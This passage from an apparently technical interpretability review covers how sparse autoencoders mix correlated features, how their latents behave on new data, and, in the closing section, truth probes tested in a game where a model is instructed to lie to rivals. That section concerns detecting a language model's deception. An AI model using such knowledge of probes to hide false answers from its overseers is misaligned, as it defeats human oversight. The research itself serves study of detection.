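Pretraining may also protect less against natural correlations, since they may already be present in the pretraining data. ImageNet pretraining helped on Waterbirds because the network learned a usable encoding of birds before it was trained on the planted correlation. But Kirichenko and colleagues mention that most ImageNet photos of butterflies also show flowers, so a network pretrained on them could carry that correlation over to a new set of butterfly photos. Datasets that pair digits with trucks arbitrarily cannot reproduce this problem.

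## What sparse dictionaries do with features that co-occur

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels, so it might help researchers notice a correlation that nobody planted. But an SAE also learns from data, and when features co-occur in those data, its dictionary can mix them or leave gaps, even if the network encodes each feature cleanly.

### The objective

An SAE computes how active each latent is for an activation vector $h$, then rebuilds $h$ from the latents' directions:

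$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh + e), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c$$

The encoder consists of the weights $E$ and constants $e$. The decoder consists of the directions in $D$ and a constant vector $c$. Training minimises the average squared reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, $\lambda\|z\|_1$. The number of latents is the dictionary's width, and the average number active at once is its L0. A larger $\lambda$ gives a lower L0. Some SAEs limit the number of active latents instead of using the penalty. A TopK SAE keeps the $k$ most active latents for each input and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit to a whole batch of inputs, so its L0 can be a fraction.

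A sparse dictionary's training loss has a sparsity term and a reconstruction term, and neither depends on whether a latent matches a feature that the network uses. The sparsity term favours using one latent instead of several for a common combination of features, which leads to splitting and absorption. The reconstruction term leads to hedging when there are too few latents, because the error falls if each latent includes a little of the features that usually occur with its main feature.

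### Splitting

Suppose a language model represents a comma as the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "punctuation" and one for "comma". A small dictionary may have room only for a punctuation latent. A larger one could represent the comma with a punctuation latent and a comma latent, for a total activity of 2, or with a single latent pointing along the sum, for an activity of about 1.41. Both reconstruct the comma perfectly, so the penalty on total activity favours the single latent. If the same happens for full stops and question marks, the larger dictionary will have no general punctuation latent, although the model may still use that feature.

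*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives this example. It also cites a finding that when researchers doubled a dictionary's width, only a third of the latents in the larger dictionary represented new concepts. The rest were sparser versions of concepts the smaller one already had.

Splitting can be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes an SAE with one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". A researcher who finds both can combine them. The same pressure toward sparsity can also produce a latent for "red triangle" when colour and shape are independent, if the dictionary has spare latents.

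### Absorption

In absorption, the general latent survives but stays silent where a more specific one fires. Suppose an image network encodes "pond" along a direction $p$ and "duck" along a perpendicular direction $d$, both of length 1. In the training photos, 20 per cent show a pond without a duck, 5 per cent show both, and none shows a duck without a pond. Consider a dictionary with two latents:

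$$z_{\mathrm{pond}} = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((p-\delta d)\cdot h\big), \qquad z_{\mathrm{duck}} = \mathrm{ReLU}(d\cdot h)$$

$$\hat h = z_{\mathrm{pond}}\,p + z_{\mathrm{duck}}\,(d+\delta p)$$

With $\delta = 0$, each latent tracks its own feature. With $\delta = 1$, the duck latent includes the whole pond direction, and the pond latent switches off whenever a duck is present. Chanin and colleagues prove that the reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1. For a photo with both features, it is $(1-\delta)p + d + \delta p = p + d$. The average total activity, however, is

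$$0.20 + 0.05\,(2-\delta)$$

which falls from 0.30 to 0.25 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. (The saving is smaller if every direction must have length 1, but it doesn't disappear.) The penalty therefore favours complete absorption.

They also trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only with another, at the rates in the pond example, the latents for those two features showed absorption and the other two remained correct. A BatchTopK SAE, which has no sparsity penalty, also showed absorption, because absorption lets another latent activate in the freed slot, which improves reconstruction.

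### The S-word that the S latent missed

First letters make a good test because the correct answer is known for every word. Chanin and colleagues studied Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model, using Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for it. They prompted the model to name the first letters of words and fitted a probe for each letter as a reference.

Latent 6510 looked like a detector for words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it catches.) But the latent did not activate on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of the word "short", activated instead.

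Latent 1085 had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe's direction (1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular), about a fifth of the main latent's. However, it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along that direction. To see whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the model's preference for the correct letter changed. For "short", latent 1085 had by far the largest effect. When they removed its component along the probe's direction before zeroing it, the effect was no longer significant.

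"A is for Absorption" then counts words that the probe classified correctly but every main latent for the letter missed, with a single other latent carrying the letter information instead. It reports absorption in every SAE tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser dictionaries. The count is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where the main latent fires weakly or several latents share the absorbed feature.

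A researcher who named latent 6510 from the inputs that activate it most could easily miss such gaps, because those inputs all start with S and don't include the words that fail to activate it. Checking recall would reveal the gaps, but it requires labels, which researchers rarely have for a feature such as deception.

### Hedging

Now suppose the dictionary for the pond photos has room for only one latent. It could represent the pond exactly and ignore the duck, but tilting its direction slightly towards the duck gives a lower error. If the encoder and decoder share a direction at an angle $\theta$ from $p$, and there are no constants, the average squared error is

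$$0.20\sin^2\theta + 0.05\,(1-\sin 2\theta)$$

The error is lowest when $\tan 2\theta = 0.5$, which makes $\theta$ about 13 degrees. It is then 0.038, compared with 0.050 for a pure pond latent. The best latent contains about 0.24 times as much duck as pond.

In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained a single latent on two artificial, perpendicular features. The first was present in 25 per cent of inputs, and they varied how often the second appeared with it.

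| Chance of second feature when first is present | Chance when first is absent | What the latent learned | Effect of a stronger penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | First feature only | Not needed |
| 20% | 0% | First, plus about a quarter as much of the second | No improvement |
| 20% | 10% | First, plus some of the second | Removed the mixing |
| 10% | 20% | First, minus some of the second | No improvement |

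The 20 and 0 per cent case matches the pond example, and its result agrees with the calculation. The penalty helped only in the 20 and 10 per cent case, where mixing in the second feature increases the penalty by making the latent fire on inputs with only that feature. If the second feature never occurs alone, no such inputs exist, and a negative component doesn't make the latent fire more often.

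Adding a second latent solved the hedging problem for both the positively and the negatively correlated features. For features in a strict hierarchy, such as duck and pond, a second latent tends to replace hedging with absorption.

The true features in a language model are unknown, so Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging indirectly. They continued training a trained SAE on the same text with and without 64 added latents, then compared the original latents' decoder directions. If the original latents had contained parts of the features that the new ones captured, they should lose those parts. The researchers measured the change along the new latents' directions and subtracted the change along random directions.

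In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, the resulting score was much higher in narrow dictionaries, especially those with 4,096 latents or fewer. It was still above zero at 65,536 latents, the widest tested. In one case, a single added latent came to respond to links to style sheets in web pages. The latent that lost the most along the new direction responded to "rel", an attribute that such links use.

The trend with width is what we would expect from hedging. The score that remains at a width of 65,536 is weaker evidence for it, because new latents point along directions that are common in the data, and ordinary differences between two training runs may also be larger along those directions than along random ones.

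### Too few active latents

A dictionary with a latent for every feature can still mix the features if too few latents may be active at once. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested this in *Sparse but Wrong* with five perpendicular features, each present in 40 per cent of inputs, so each input had two on average. One feature had a correlation of 0.4 with each of the other four, which were otherwise uncorrelated with one another.

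A BatchTopK SAE with five latents and an L0 of 2 learned all five features. When L0 was set to 1.8 and training started from the correct dictionary, the SAE moved away from it. The latents for the four other features each acquired a positive component of the shared feature, but no component of the other three. When the correlation was −0.4, the component was negative.

Mixing increased as the correlation rose from −0.5 to 0.5, and there was none at zero. It also increased as L0 fell further below 2. Below an L0 of 1.7, the latents barely resembled the true features.

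The negative components may matter most in language, because most topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a latent for French poetry could contain a negative component of the Harry Potter feature, because the two rarely appear in the same text.

Their larger test had 50 features, 11 of them present on average. With L0 set to 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while the correct dictionary, restricted to the same L0, had an error of 4.88. Researchers often compare SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations at a given sparsity, which here would lead them to reject the correct dictionary. Setting L0 too low affected every latent, while setting it too high also did damage but left many latents correct.

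### What these latents would report if the correlation broke

None of these experiments trained a dictionary on one pattern of co-occurrence and tested it on another, but the toy dictionaries imply what would happen. The table applies them to the pond photos and to a duck on a lawn, a combination that never appears in the training data. The absorbing dictionary has $\delta = 1$, and the hedging dictionary has the single tilted latent.

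| Photo | Absorbing: pond latent | Absorbing: duck latent | Hedging: "pond" latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pond, no duck | 1 | 0 | 0.97 |
| Pond and duck | 0 | 1 | 1.20 |
| Duck on a lawn | 0 | 1 | 0.23 |

In the absorbing dictionary, the pond latent is correctly inactive for the duck on the lawn, but it would also be inactive if the duck were on a pond. The duck latent's direction is $d+p$, so the reconstruction contains a full-strength pond that isn't in the photo. A researcher who used that latent to add a duck to the network's representation would add a pond as well. The hedging latent would indicate a faint pond, and a researcher reading it couldn't tell that a duck had caused this.

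One experiment in *A is for Absorption* comes close to testing such a break. In both the training data and the examples shown, the specific feature occurred with the general one 95 per cent of the time and alone 5 per cent. Absorption was only partial. When both features were present, the general latent fired at 0.67, compared with 1.00 when the general feature was alone. When only the specific feature was present, its latent fired at 0.95. If the specific latent's direction has length 1 and the reconstruction is nearly perfect when both features are present, these figures imply the SAE adds about 0.3 of the general feature where it is absent. Including 5 per cent exceptions in training would therefore reduce this error but not remove it.

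A shift can also make a latent's interpretation less accurate while the hierarchy still holds. Suppose "short" accounts for 1 per cent of S-words in the training text, and the S latent fires on every S-word except "short", so its recall is 99 per cent. In a set of clothing reviews where "short" makes up 30 per cent of S-words, recall would drop to 70 per cent, even though "short" still starts with S and neither the model nor the dictionary has changed.

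Negative components can cause errors when features appear in unusual combinations. If the encoder shares the decoder's negative component, as it did in the hedging experiments, the French poetry latent would respond more weakly to a French poem about Harry Potter.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues designed the matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. It sums the reconstruction errors of several nested dictionaries:

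$$\sum_{m}\|h-\hat h_m\|^2$$

where $\hat h_m$ uses only the first $m$ latents. In their main experiment $m$ took five values from 2,048 to 65,536. If the pond latent is in the smallest dictionary and the duck latent is not, a pond latent that switches off for ducks leaves the smallest dictionary with no way to rebuild the pond. The gap now has a cost.

On the first-letter test for Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 40, the matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the ordinary SAE needed three. However, it explained slightly less of the variance in the activations (70 per cent, compared with 72) and took about 50 per cent longer to train.

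However, the inner dictionaries hedge because they are narrow, so *Feature Hedging* proposes giving their errors less weight. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, while absorption subtracts some, so the two can cancel. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common specific ones, a weight of 0.25 on the inner error gave a nearly perfect dictionary. When the specific features differed in frequency, no single weight worked for all of them.

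For Gemma-2-2B, the researchers multiplied the weight by 0.75 at each step inwards. This improved several benchmark scores over both the ordinary SAE and the standard matryoshka SAE, and absorption stayed low.

Some of those benchmarks are doubtful, including spurious correlation removal, which would be especially relevant here. In that benchmark, the researcher trains a probe on data in which two properties always coincide, such as profession and gender, then sets the latents most associated with gender to zero and measures how much of the probe's bias disappears. A related score, targeted probe perturbation, measures whether removing the latents for one class damages only the probe for that class. Bussmann and colleagues reported that matryoshka SAEs clearly beat the alternatives on both, and took this as evidence of better-separated concepts.

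Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, advises against using either score. When the test removed 500 latents, both scores fell as SAEs trained, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. On artificial data with known features, better dictionaries tended to score lower on spurious correlation removal when the test removed many latents. The paper didn't cover the absorption measure.

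*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides better support for matryoshka SAEs. It compares five SAE designs on an artificial dataset with 16,384 known features, including correlated and hierarchical ones. Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, despite relatively poor reconstruction. No design matched them perfectly, even though the features were constructed as linear directions, the case SAEs are designed for. According to *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), the nested design also doesn't guarantee that separate training runs find the same features.

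### Finding the right sparsity

Correcting L0 is simple if the number of features present is known. That number is unknown in a language model, so *Sparse but Wrong* proposes an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of decoder directions. Latents that share components of the same features point in more similar directions, so the average should rise as mixing gets worse. In the 50-feature test, the average was lowest at the true L0 of 11.

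In SAEs with 32,768 latents for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the measure rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Probes built on a few latents also performed best near 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, which would mean they mix correlated features. But the measure sometimes changes little over a wide range of L0 values, so the researchers recommend it for ruling out values that are clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0, since some latents seemed to improve at 750 while others deteriorated.

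The first-letter results point to a lower L0 range. *A is for Absorption* reports the cleanest letter latents at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the second, though the best value differed between letters. The two studies don't directly contradict each other, because they used different SAEs and *Sparse but Wrong* averaged over more than 100 tasks. Still, the setting that works best on average may not suit a particular feature.

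Another approach is to train with two different numbers of active latents at once. The LessWrong post *l0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* describes a toy model with 20 features, of which five are present on average. Training with four active latents mixed the most common feature into all the others, and training with eight broke most latents in less systematic ways. Training on the sum of the two errors, with 20 times as much weight on the error for eight latents, recovered every feature. The post doesn't test this on a language model.

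### Errors of the dictionary and entanglement in the network

In the toy experiments, the researchers had given every feature its own direction, so the dictionary caused the mixing. The same is true of "short", since the probe could recover its first letter from the SAE's input activations. In other cases, a latent that responds to two features might accurately describe a network that has merged them, as the narrow autoencoders did with words that usually occur together.

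The dictionary's training data may also be the cause. If ducks and ponds always occur together in those data, the SAE only receives the sum $p+d$. One latent along the sum is then the sparsest perfect description, and neither a wider dictionary nor a different L0 will separate the features. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, exclude this case by assumption when they prove that separate training runs will find nearly the same dictionary.

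| Why one latent responds to both features | Can a probe fitted on examples of each feature alone separate them? | What could separate them in the dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| The dictionary is too narrow or too sparse | Yes | More latents, or a higher L0 |
| The features never occur apart in the dictionary's training data | Yes | Data in which they occur apart |
| The network has merged them | No | Nothing, unless the network itself changes |

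If a linear probe fails to separate two features, the result isn't conclusive, because their directions may merely overlap. The test also needs labelled examples of each feature without the other, which an SAE was supposed to make unnecessary. Another test is to widen the dictionary and check whether the old latent changes. This requires no labels, but it can detect mixing only with features that the new latents learn.

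## Sparse dictionaries applied to data they were not trained on

Some latents respond sensibly to data unlike anything in the dictionary's training set. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on middle-layer activations from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, using only text. Their Golden Gate Bridge latent also responded to pictures of the bridge. On the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge, it had the highest average activation of any latent in each of several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Vietnamese. The network apparently encodes the bridge along a similar direction for descriptions and photographs.

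Pictures are a diversity shift, however, and the things that usually appear with the bridge still appear with it. Photographs of the bridge tend to show the bay, and some of the Wikipedia sentences mention San Francisco. A latent for San Francisco landmarks might have responded to all of these photographs and sentences, and the bridge latent does seem to respond weakly to other landmarks in the city.

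Templeton and colleagues distinguish specificity (when a latent fires, the concept is present) from sensitivity (when the concept is present, the latent fires). To measure specificity, they had another model rate about 1,000 activations for each of four latents, and the strong activations all fitted the labels well. They took those activations from the dictionary's own training data and used pictures only as illustrations. They found sensitivity hard to measure because it requires an unbiased sample of texts about the concept.

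The text that Templeton and colleagues used to train their SAE contained no conversations in the format that Claude uses with its users. When they asked Claude in that format what it was like to be Claude, latents for ghosts and for AI becoming self-aware were among the most active. They say this doesn't show that the model is self-aware, and that it is unclear how the model uses these latents. They also warn against reading too much into latents with alarming labels, since a model can represent lies without telling any.

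### Three features in two dimensions

Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran a stricter test on artificial data, keeping the features the same and changing only their combinations. Their smallest example stores three features in two dimensions, each with a strength between 0 and 1 when present. The training inputs contain features 1 and 2 or features 2 and 3, and the test inputs contain features 1 and 3. The task is to determine whether feature 1's strength exceeds 0.5.

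Suppose the three directions have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart. A linear probe can solve the training task perfectly by cancelling the overlap between features 1 and 2. In two dimensions, this leaves it no freedom to cancel feature 3 as well. If $z_1$ and $z_3$ are the strengths of features 1 and 3, the probe's score on any input is

$$s = z_1 - z_3$$

This does no harm in training, because feature 1 is absent whenever feature 3 is present, so a negative score gives the right answer. But if a test input has $z_1 = 0.9$ and $z_3 = 0.8$, the score is 0.1, and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as below 0.5. If all strengths between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the probe gets 37.5 per cent of the test inputs wrong. Every error is a missed positive, which would be the dangerous kind if feature 1 were a warning sign. More training data of the same kind would not help, because no other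 linear boundary classifies all the training inputs correctly.

An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, but it uses the same weights for every input, and training fits those weights to the feature combinations in the training data. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues added a layer to the encoder in this example, the SAE recovered the features almost perfectly on familiar combinations. On the new combination, its latents still indicated one of the familiar pairs every time.

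The alternative is to hold the dictionary fixed and solve for each activation vector's code separately, minimising reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty, as in SAE training.

The FISTA algorithm starts with every entry of the code $z$ at zero. At each step it adjusts the entries to reduce the reconstruction error, then shrinks them all towards zero, which sets the smallest to exactly zero. It repeats this until $z$ settles, typically a hundred times or more, so a feature removed in an early step can return in a later one.

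In the example, the three directions sum to zero, so the strengths (0.9, 0, 0.8) and (1.0, 0.1, 0.9) produce the same activations. If strengths cannot be negative, a sparsity penalty with a small weight selects strengths close to the first set, which is correct. The calculation uses only the activations and the directions, so it does not matter that features 1 and 3 never occurred together in training.

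Barin-Pacela and colleagues think the problem affects real models. By their estimate, a layer that encodes a million features, with 100 present at a time, needs about 920 dimensions for nonlinear methods to recover them and about 20,000 for linear methods. A typical layer has 4,096. Both estimates are rough because the researchers set the unknown constants in their formulas to 1.

### The same test with more features

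In the larger experiments, each input contained ten features from a list of between 50 and 10,000. During training, feature 1 appeared only with other features from the first half of the list, and in the test it appeared only with features from the second half. Features from both halves also appeared in training inputs without feature 1, so only their combinations with feature 1 were new in the test.

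When given the true directions, FISTA produced codes that supported an accuracy of about 0.97 on the new combinations at every size. The activations therefore contained enough information to solve the task.

In practice the directions are unknown. Barin-Pacela and colleagues learned them by alternating between solving for the codes with the current dictionary and adjusting the dictionary to reduce the error. With up to 500 features, the method reached an accuracy of 0.92 on the new combinations, against 0.83 for a linear probe on the raw activations. With many more features, it was less accurate than the probe. At 10,000 features, the average correlation between its codes and the matching true features was about 0.3. It did about as badly on familiar combinations as on new ones, which suggests that learning the directions had become the main difficulty.

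SAE latents had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size, even with more data. With 100 features, increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 1,000 raised the correlation for learned sparse coding from about 0.5 to 0.98. Two kinds of SAE levelled off at around 0.35 to 0.45 even with 100,000 examples, and a third got worse.

### Whether the dictionary or the encoder is at fault

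Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck. Their main evidence is an experiment that kept each SAE's learned dictionary but replaced its encoder with FISTA. For most SAEs this made little difference, and the correlation with the true features stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. Sparse coding that learned its own dictionary reached 0.75 to 0.95, except at the largest sizes. With 5,000 features, the SAEs' directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true ones, which is too low for a better encoder to help much.

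However, some of their other results suggest that the problem lies in the encoder. With 100 features, a TopK SAE learned directions with a cosine similarity of 0.93 to the true ones, but only about half of the latents its encoder activated were correct. FISTA with the same dictionary achieved a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations, roughly double that of the SAE's own encoder in the experiments on training-set size. In the three-feature example, a larger encoder fixed the familiar combinations but left the new one completely wrong.

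The encoder therefore seems to limit performance once the dictionary is good. The claim about the dictionary is better supported when there are many features, where neither SAEs nor sparse coding learned a good dictionary. Language models probably have that many features.

### Sparse probing in language models

Sparse probing means fitting a probe to the latents of a dictionary instead of the raw activations. Barin-Pacela and colleagues used it to test their method on two small language models, with eight tasks such as classifying product reviews and news articles. For Gemma-2-2B, probes averaged 95.8 per cent accuracy on the codes from learned sparse coding, 95.6 per cent on raw activations and 94.6 per cent on the latents of a TopK SAE.

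This test did not withhold any combinations, and the researchers note that no public benchmark withholds combinations of concepts in natural language. The result shows that solving for each code separately is practical with a dictionary of 16,384 latents, but not that it helps when a correlation breaks.

As evidence about distribution shift, Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite a comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which suggested that linear probes on raw activations classify out-of-distribution text better than probes on SAE latents. The Google DeepMind team described earlier had predicted that SAE-based probes would generalise better, but also found this to be mostly false. The two findings aren't fully independent, because Neel Nanda worked on both.

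Barin-Pacela and colleagues reply that such results show a problem with SAE encoders and dictionaries, not with sparse coding in general. That is possible, but their evidence for it comes from artificial data. Sparse probing can also fail for a simpler reason. If every labelled photo shows either both a bird and a pond or neither, a probe for birds that is limited to one latent could pick the pond latent, even if the dictionary has perfect latents for both.

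### A condition that an optimal dictionary must meet

In a real language model, researchers can't compare latents with the true features, but they can check whether the dictionary could be optimal for the new data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must satisfy, whatever the data.

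The simplest condition concerns two latents, A and B, whose directions form an angle $\theta$:

$$1-\cos\theta \;\le\; \max_{\text{inputs with } z_A = 0}\; \frac{z_B}{\bar z_B}$$

Here $z_A$ and $z_B$ are the latents' activities, and $\bar z_B$ is the average activity of B over all inputs, including those where it is inactive. The inequality requires B to be active enough on at least one input where A is inactive. If the directions are perpendicular, the left side is 1, so B must reach its average activity on at least one such input.

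Suppose A responds to dogs and B to labradors. B never fires without A, so the right side is 0 and the condition fails unless the two directions are identical. A dictionary with such a pair can't be optimal, because it could lower its training loss, for example through absorption.

The condition is easy to meet because a latent that seldom fires has a low average, so firing once without the other latent is often enough. Meeting it is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary fits. A failure usually means that one latent now fires only when the other does.

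Dorrell applied the test to an SAE with 24,576 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2 small. None of the 14 million pairs of sufficiently active latents failed on OpenWebText, the SAE's training data, and none failed on English Wikipedia. Some pairs failed on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code, and failures were more common on datasets less like OpenWebText.

Dorrell also kept the text the same and applied the layer-8 SAE to other layers:

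| Layer | Variance the SAE failed to explain (%) | Pairs that failed the condition |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 77 | 146 |
| 6 | 47 | 22 |
| 7 | 30 | 0 |
| 8 (training layer) | 14 | 0 |
| 9 | 25 | 0 |
| 10 | 138 | 3 |

The number of failures is only a rough guide to how badly the dictionary fits. At layer 7, the unexplained variance was twice as high as at layer 8, but no pair failed. At layer 10, the dictionary's reconstruction was worse than always guessing the average, but only three pairs failed. A single latent can also account for most of the failures. One latent that fired on some of the first 40 tokens in each passage at layer 8 fired on all of them at layer 6, where it was involved in 18 of the 22 failures.

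### Foreign words, islands and indentation

The pairs that failed show how latents can behave differently on new data. In OpenWebText, one latent fired on foreign words in English text, such as "résumé", and almost never fired when grammatical latents for words like "as" and "like" did. On French Wikipedia it fired very widely, including every time one of these grammatical latents fired. The label "foreign word" might still be defensible for French text, but the latent no longer picks out anything unusual.

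One pair of latents behaved differently on Python code than on OpenWebText. In OpenWebText, one latent responded to stray spaces and the other to islands and beaches, and the two never fired together. In Python code, the first responded to indentation, and the second fired only inside nested indentation. A researcher who relied on the second latent's original label would wrongly conclude that the code was about islands and beaches.

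Dorrell's test revealed the problem without labels. Counting active latents would have missed it, because both of these latents kept firing. However, the test can detect a change of meaning only if the change creates a forbidden relation between latents. If the islands latent had responded on its own to some other part of the code, the pair might have passed.

An optimal dictionary also can't leave a pattern in its reconstruction error if adding the pattern to an existing latent would reduce the error by more than it increases the sparsity penalty. The GPT-2 SAEs met this condition on English, French and German text but failed it on code. The failure was marginal for the main SAE but clear for one with only 768 latents. The pattern this smaller SAE left in its error mainly separated indentation from fragments of variable names.

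These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell derives them for an ideal dictionary without the restrictions of a real encoder. A dictionary's failure doesn't show that the network has lost a feature. The experiments on new datasets used the same network throughout, and it may have encoded islands and indentation well.

### Refitting the dictionary to new data

A dictionary that no longer fits can be retrained, but the geometry-adaptive explainer takes less compute. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces this method for SAEs and transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but reads the input to one part of a layer and predicts that part's output. On any dataset, most of the variation in a layer's activations lies along a limited number of directions, which span the active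 subspace. Lim and colleagues argue that a shift rotates this subspace away from the one the dictionary covers. They call the distance between the two subspaces the faithfulness gap.

The method keeps the encoder and changes only the dictionary's directions:

1. Rotate all the directions together into the new active subspace, choosing the rotation that changes them least.
2. Refit the individual directions to reconstruct the new activations, with penalties for leaving the subspace or moving far from the rotated dictionary.

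It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activation vectors. For Pythia-1.4B, a small language model, it took about three seconds, while retraining took about four hours.

Lim and colleagues tested the method on recent web pages, financial filings and prompts designed to provoke false answers. They measured, among other things, how much the network's output changes when they remove the 32 most important latents, on a normalised scale where higher is better. For a GPT-2 transcoder on the misleading prompts, the method raised the score from 0.74 to 0.96. Retraining lowered it to 0.53, and the best alternative reached 0.92. For an SAE on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, the score rose only from 0.789 to 0.794. For Pythia SAEs, full retraining was slightly better than the method on a few measures.

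The faithfulness gap explains only part of this. In the GPT-2 test, rotation alone reduced the gap from 7.63 to 0, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44, so a dictionary can cover exactly the right subspace and still describe the network worse than before. Refitting without the rotation raised the score to 0.85 but left a gap of 5.88. The full method did best, with a gap of 1.59.

The pond photos from the previous section show why. The absorbing dictionary had one direction for the pond, $p$, and another for the duck with a pond included, $d+p$. When we apply it to photos of ducks on lawns and of empty ponds, the new activations lie in the plane spanned by $p$ and $d$. The dictionary already covers that plane, so the gap is zero and the rotation changes nothing. The duck latent still adds a pond to every duck on a lawn. Refitting would correct this by moving the duck latent's direction towards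 $d$, but the dictionary would then leave out the pond in photos that contain both a duck and a pond.

Since the encoder doesn't change, the same latents fire at the same strengths before and after the adjustment. Lim and colleagues point out that the latents' meanings or effects may still change. If a researcher used the method on Python code, the islands latent would still fire inside nested indentation. Refitting would probably turn its direction towards indentation, which would improve the reconstruction but leave the label wrong.

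They also give an example in which changing only the directions changes the explanation. For a prompt that led GPT-2 to predict "American", they measured how much three latents favoured nationality words over unrelated words. With the same latents and the same activity, the total was −0.55 using the original directions, meaning that the latents pushed away from nationalities, and +1.39 using the adjusted directions. The positive figure fits the prediction better, but this is a single prompt, and the measure is calculated from the dictionary's directions, not by changing the network.

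### Testing whether a latent has kept its meaning

To find out what a latent responds to on new data, a researcher needs inputs that separate the feature from whatever usually occurs with it. Templeton and colleagues tested one latent this way by hand, on a small scale. It fired when a Python program contained the misspelled variable name "rihgt", so it could have been responding to typing errors, to Python errors or to code errors in general. It did not fire on the same misspelling in an English sentence, but it did fire on similar mistakes in two other programming languages and on a division by zero, which involves no misspelling. These results suggest that it responds to code errors in general.

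The same approach would make the picture test more informative. The researcher could show the model images of the Golden Gate Bridge pasted onto other backgrounds, San Francisco Bay without the bridge, and similar red bridges elsewhere. If the latent has kept its meaning, it should fire on the first set and little or not at all on the other two.

Such tests mostly measure specificity. Measuring sensitivity requires a labelled sample of inputs that contain the feature, chosen without looking at the latent. Templeton and colleagues did not show that their latent responds to every kind of coding error, and they suspect that other latents respond to some kinds. A latent can also become less sensitive on new data without becoming less specific, as in the earlier example of the S latent that missed "short" in clothing reviews.

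On a new dataset, a latent may fire on exactly the right inputs but no longer affect the rest of the network in the same way. Templeton and colleagues showed that setting the code-error latent to a high value made Claude report an error in correct code, which supports their interpretation of the latent for that kind of prompt. Researchers would have to repeat the intervention on the new dataset to show that the latent has the same effect there.

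Another approach is to train a second dictionary on the new data and look for the same latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, did this for two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. SAEs trained on any two of their five datasets shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features. Principal components usually shared none, and never more than 15 per cent. Many of the features SAEs learn are therefore not specific to one dataset, although in many comparisons more than half had no match.

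A latent that reappears in new data is less likely to be a product of correlations in the original data, provided the new data lack those correlations. A latent for "duck on a pond" could reappear in several photo collections if none of them showed a duck on a lawn.

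## Truth probes tested where truth and the expected answer differ

A good truth probe could detect when a language model gives an answer that it encodes as false. However, the examples used to fit the probe often come from prompts where the model is supposed to be truthful, so the true answer is also the expected one. The two differ when the model has a reason to lie, which is when researchers most need the probe.

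### A game with allies and rivals

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) built a game that controls when truth and the expected answer differ. The prompt contains a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes on every trial (say, L for 0 and K for 1), so the letter alone does not identify the bit.

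| User | Secret bit | Prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

The labels for a truth probe come from the secret bit, and those for a prescribed-answer probe come from the last column. These columns are identical in the ally rows, so fitting on ally trials produces the same probe with either set of labels. The same happens with bird and water labels when the bird always appears with water. Jayabahu calls this complete agreement between candidate labels perfect aliasing.

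On rival trials the two labels are opposites, which fixes the relation between the probe's two AUROCs. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial where the bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the bit is 0. Counting ties as half, the AUROC for truth is

$$A_{\mathrm{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0)$$

For the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the rival trials where the bit is 0, so the scores swap places:

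$$A_{\mathrm{answer}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1)$$

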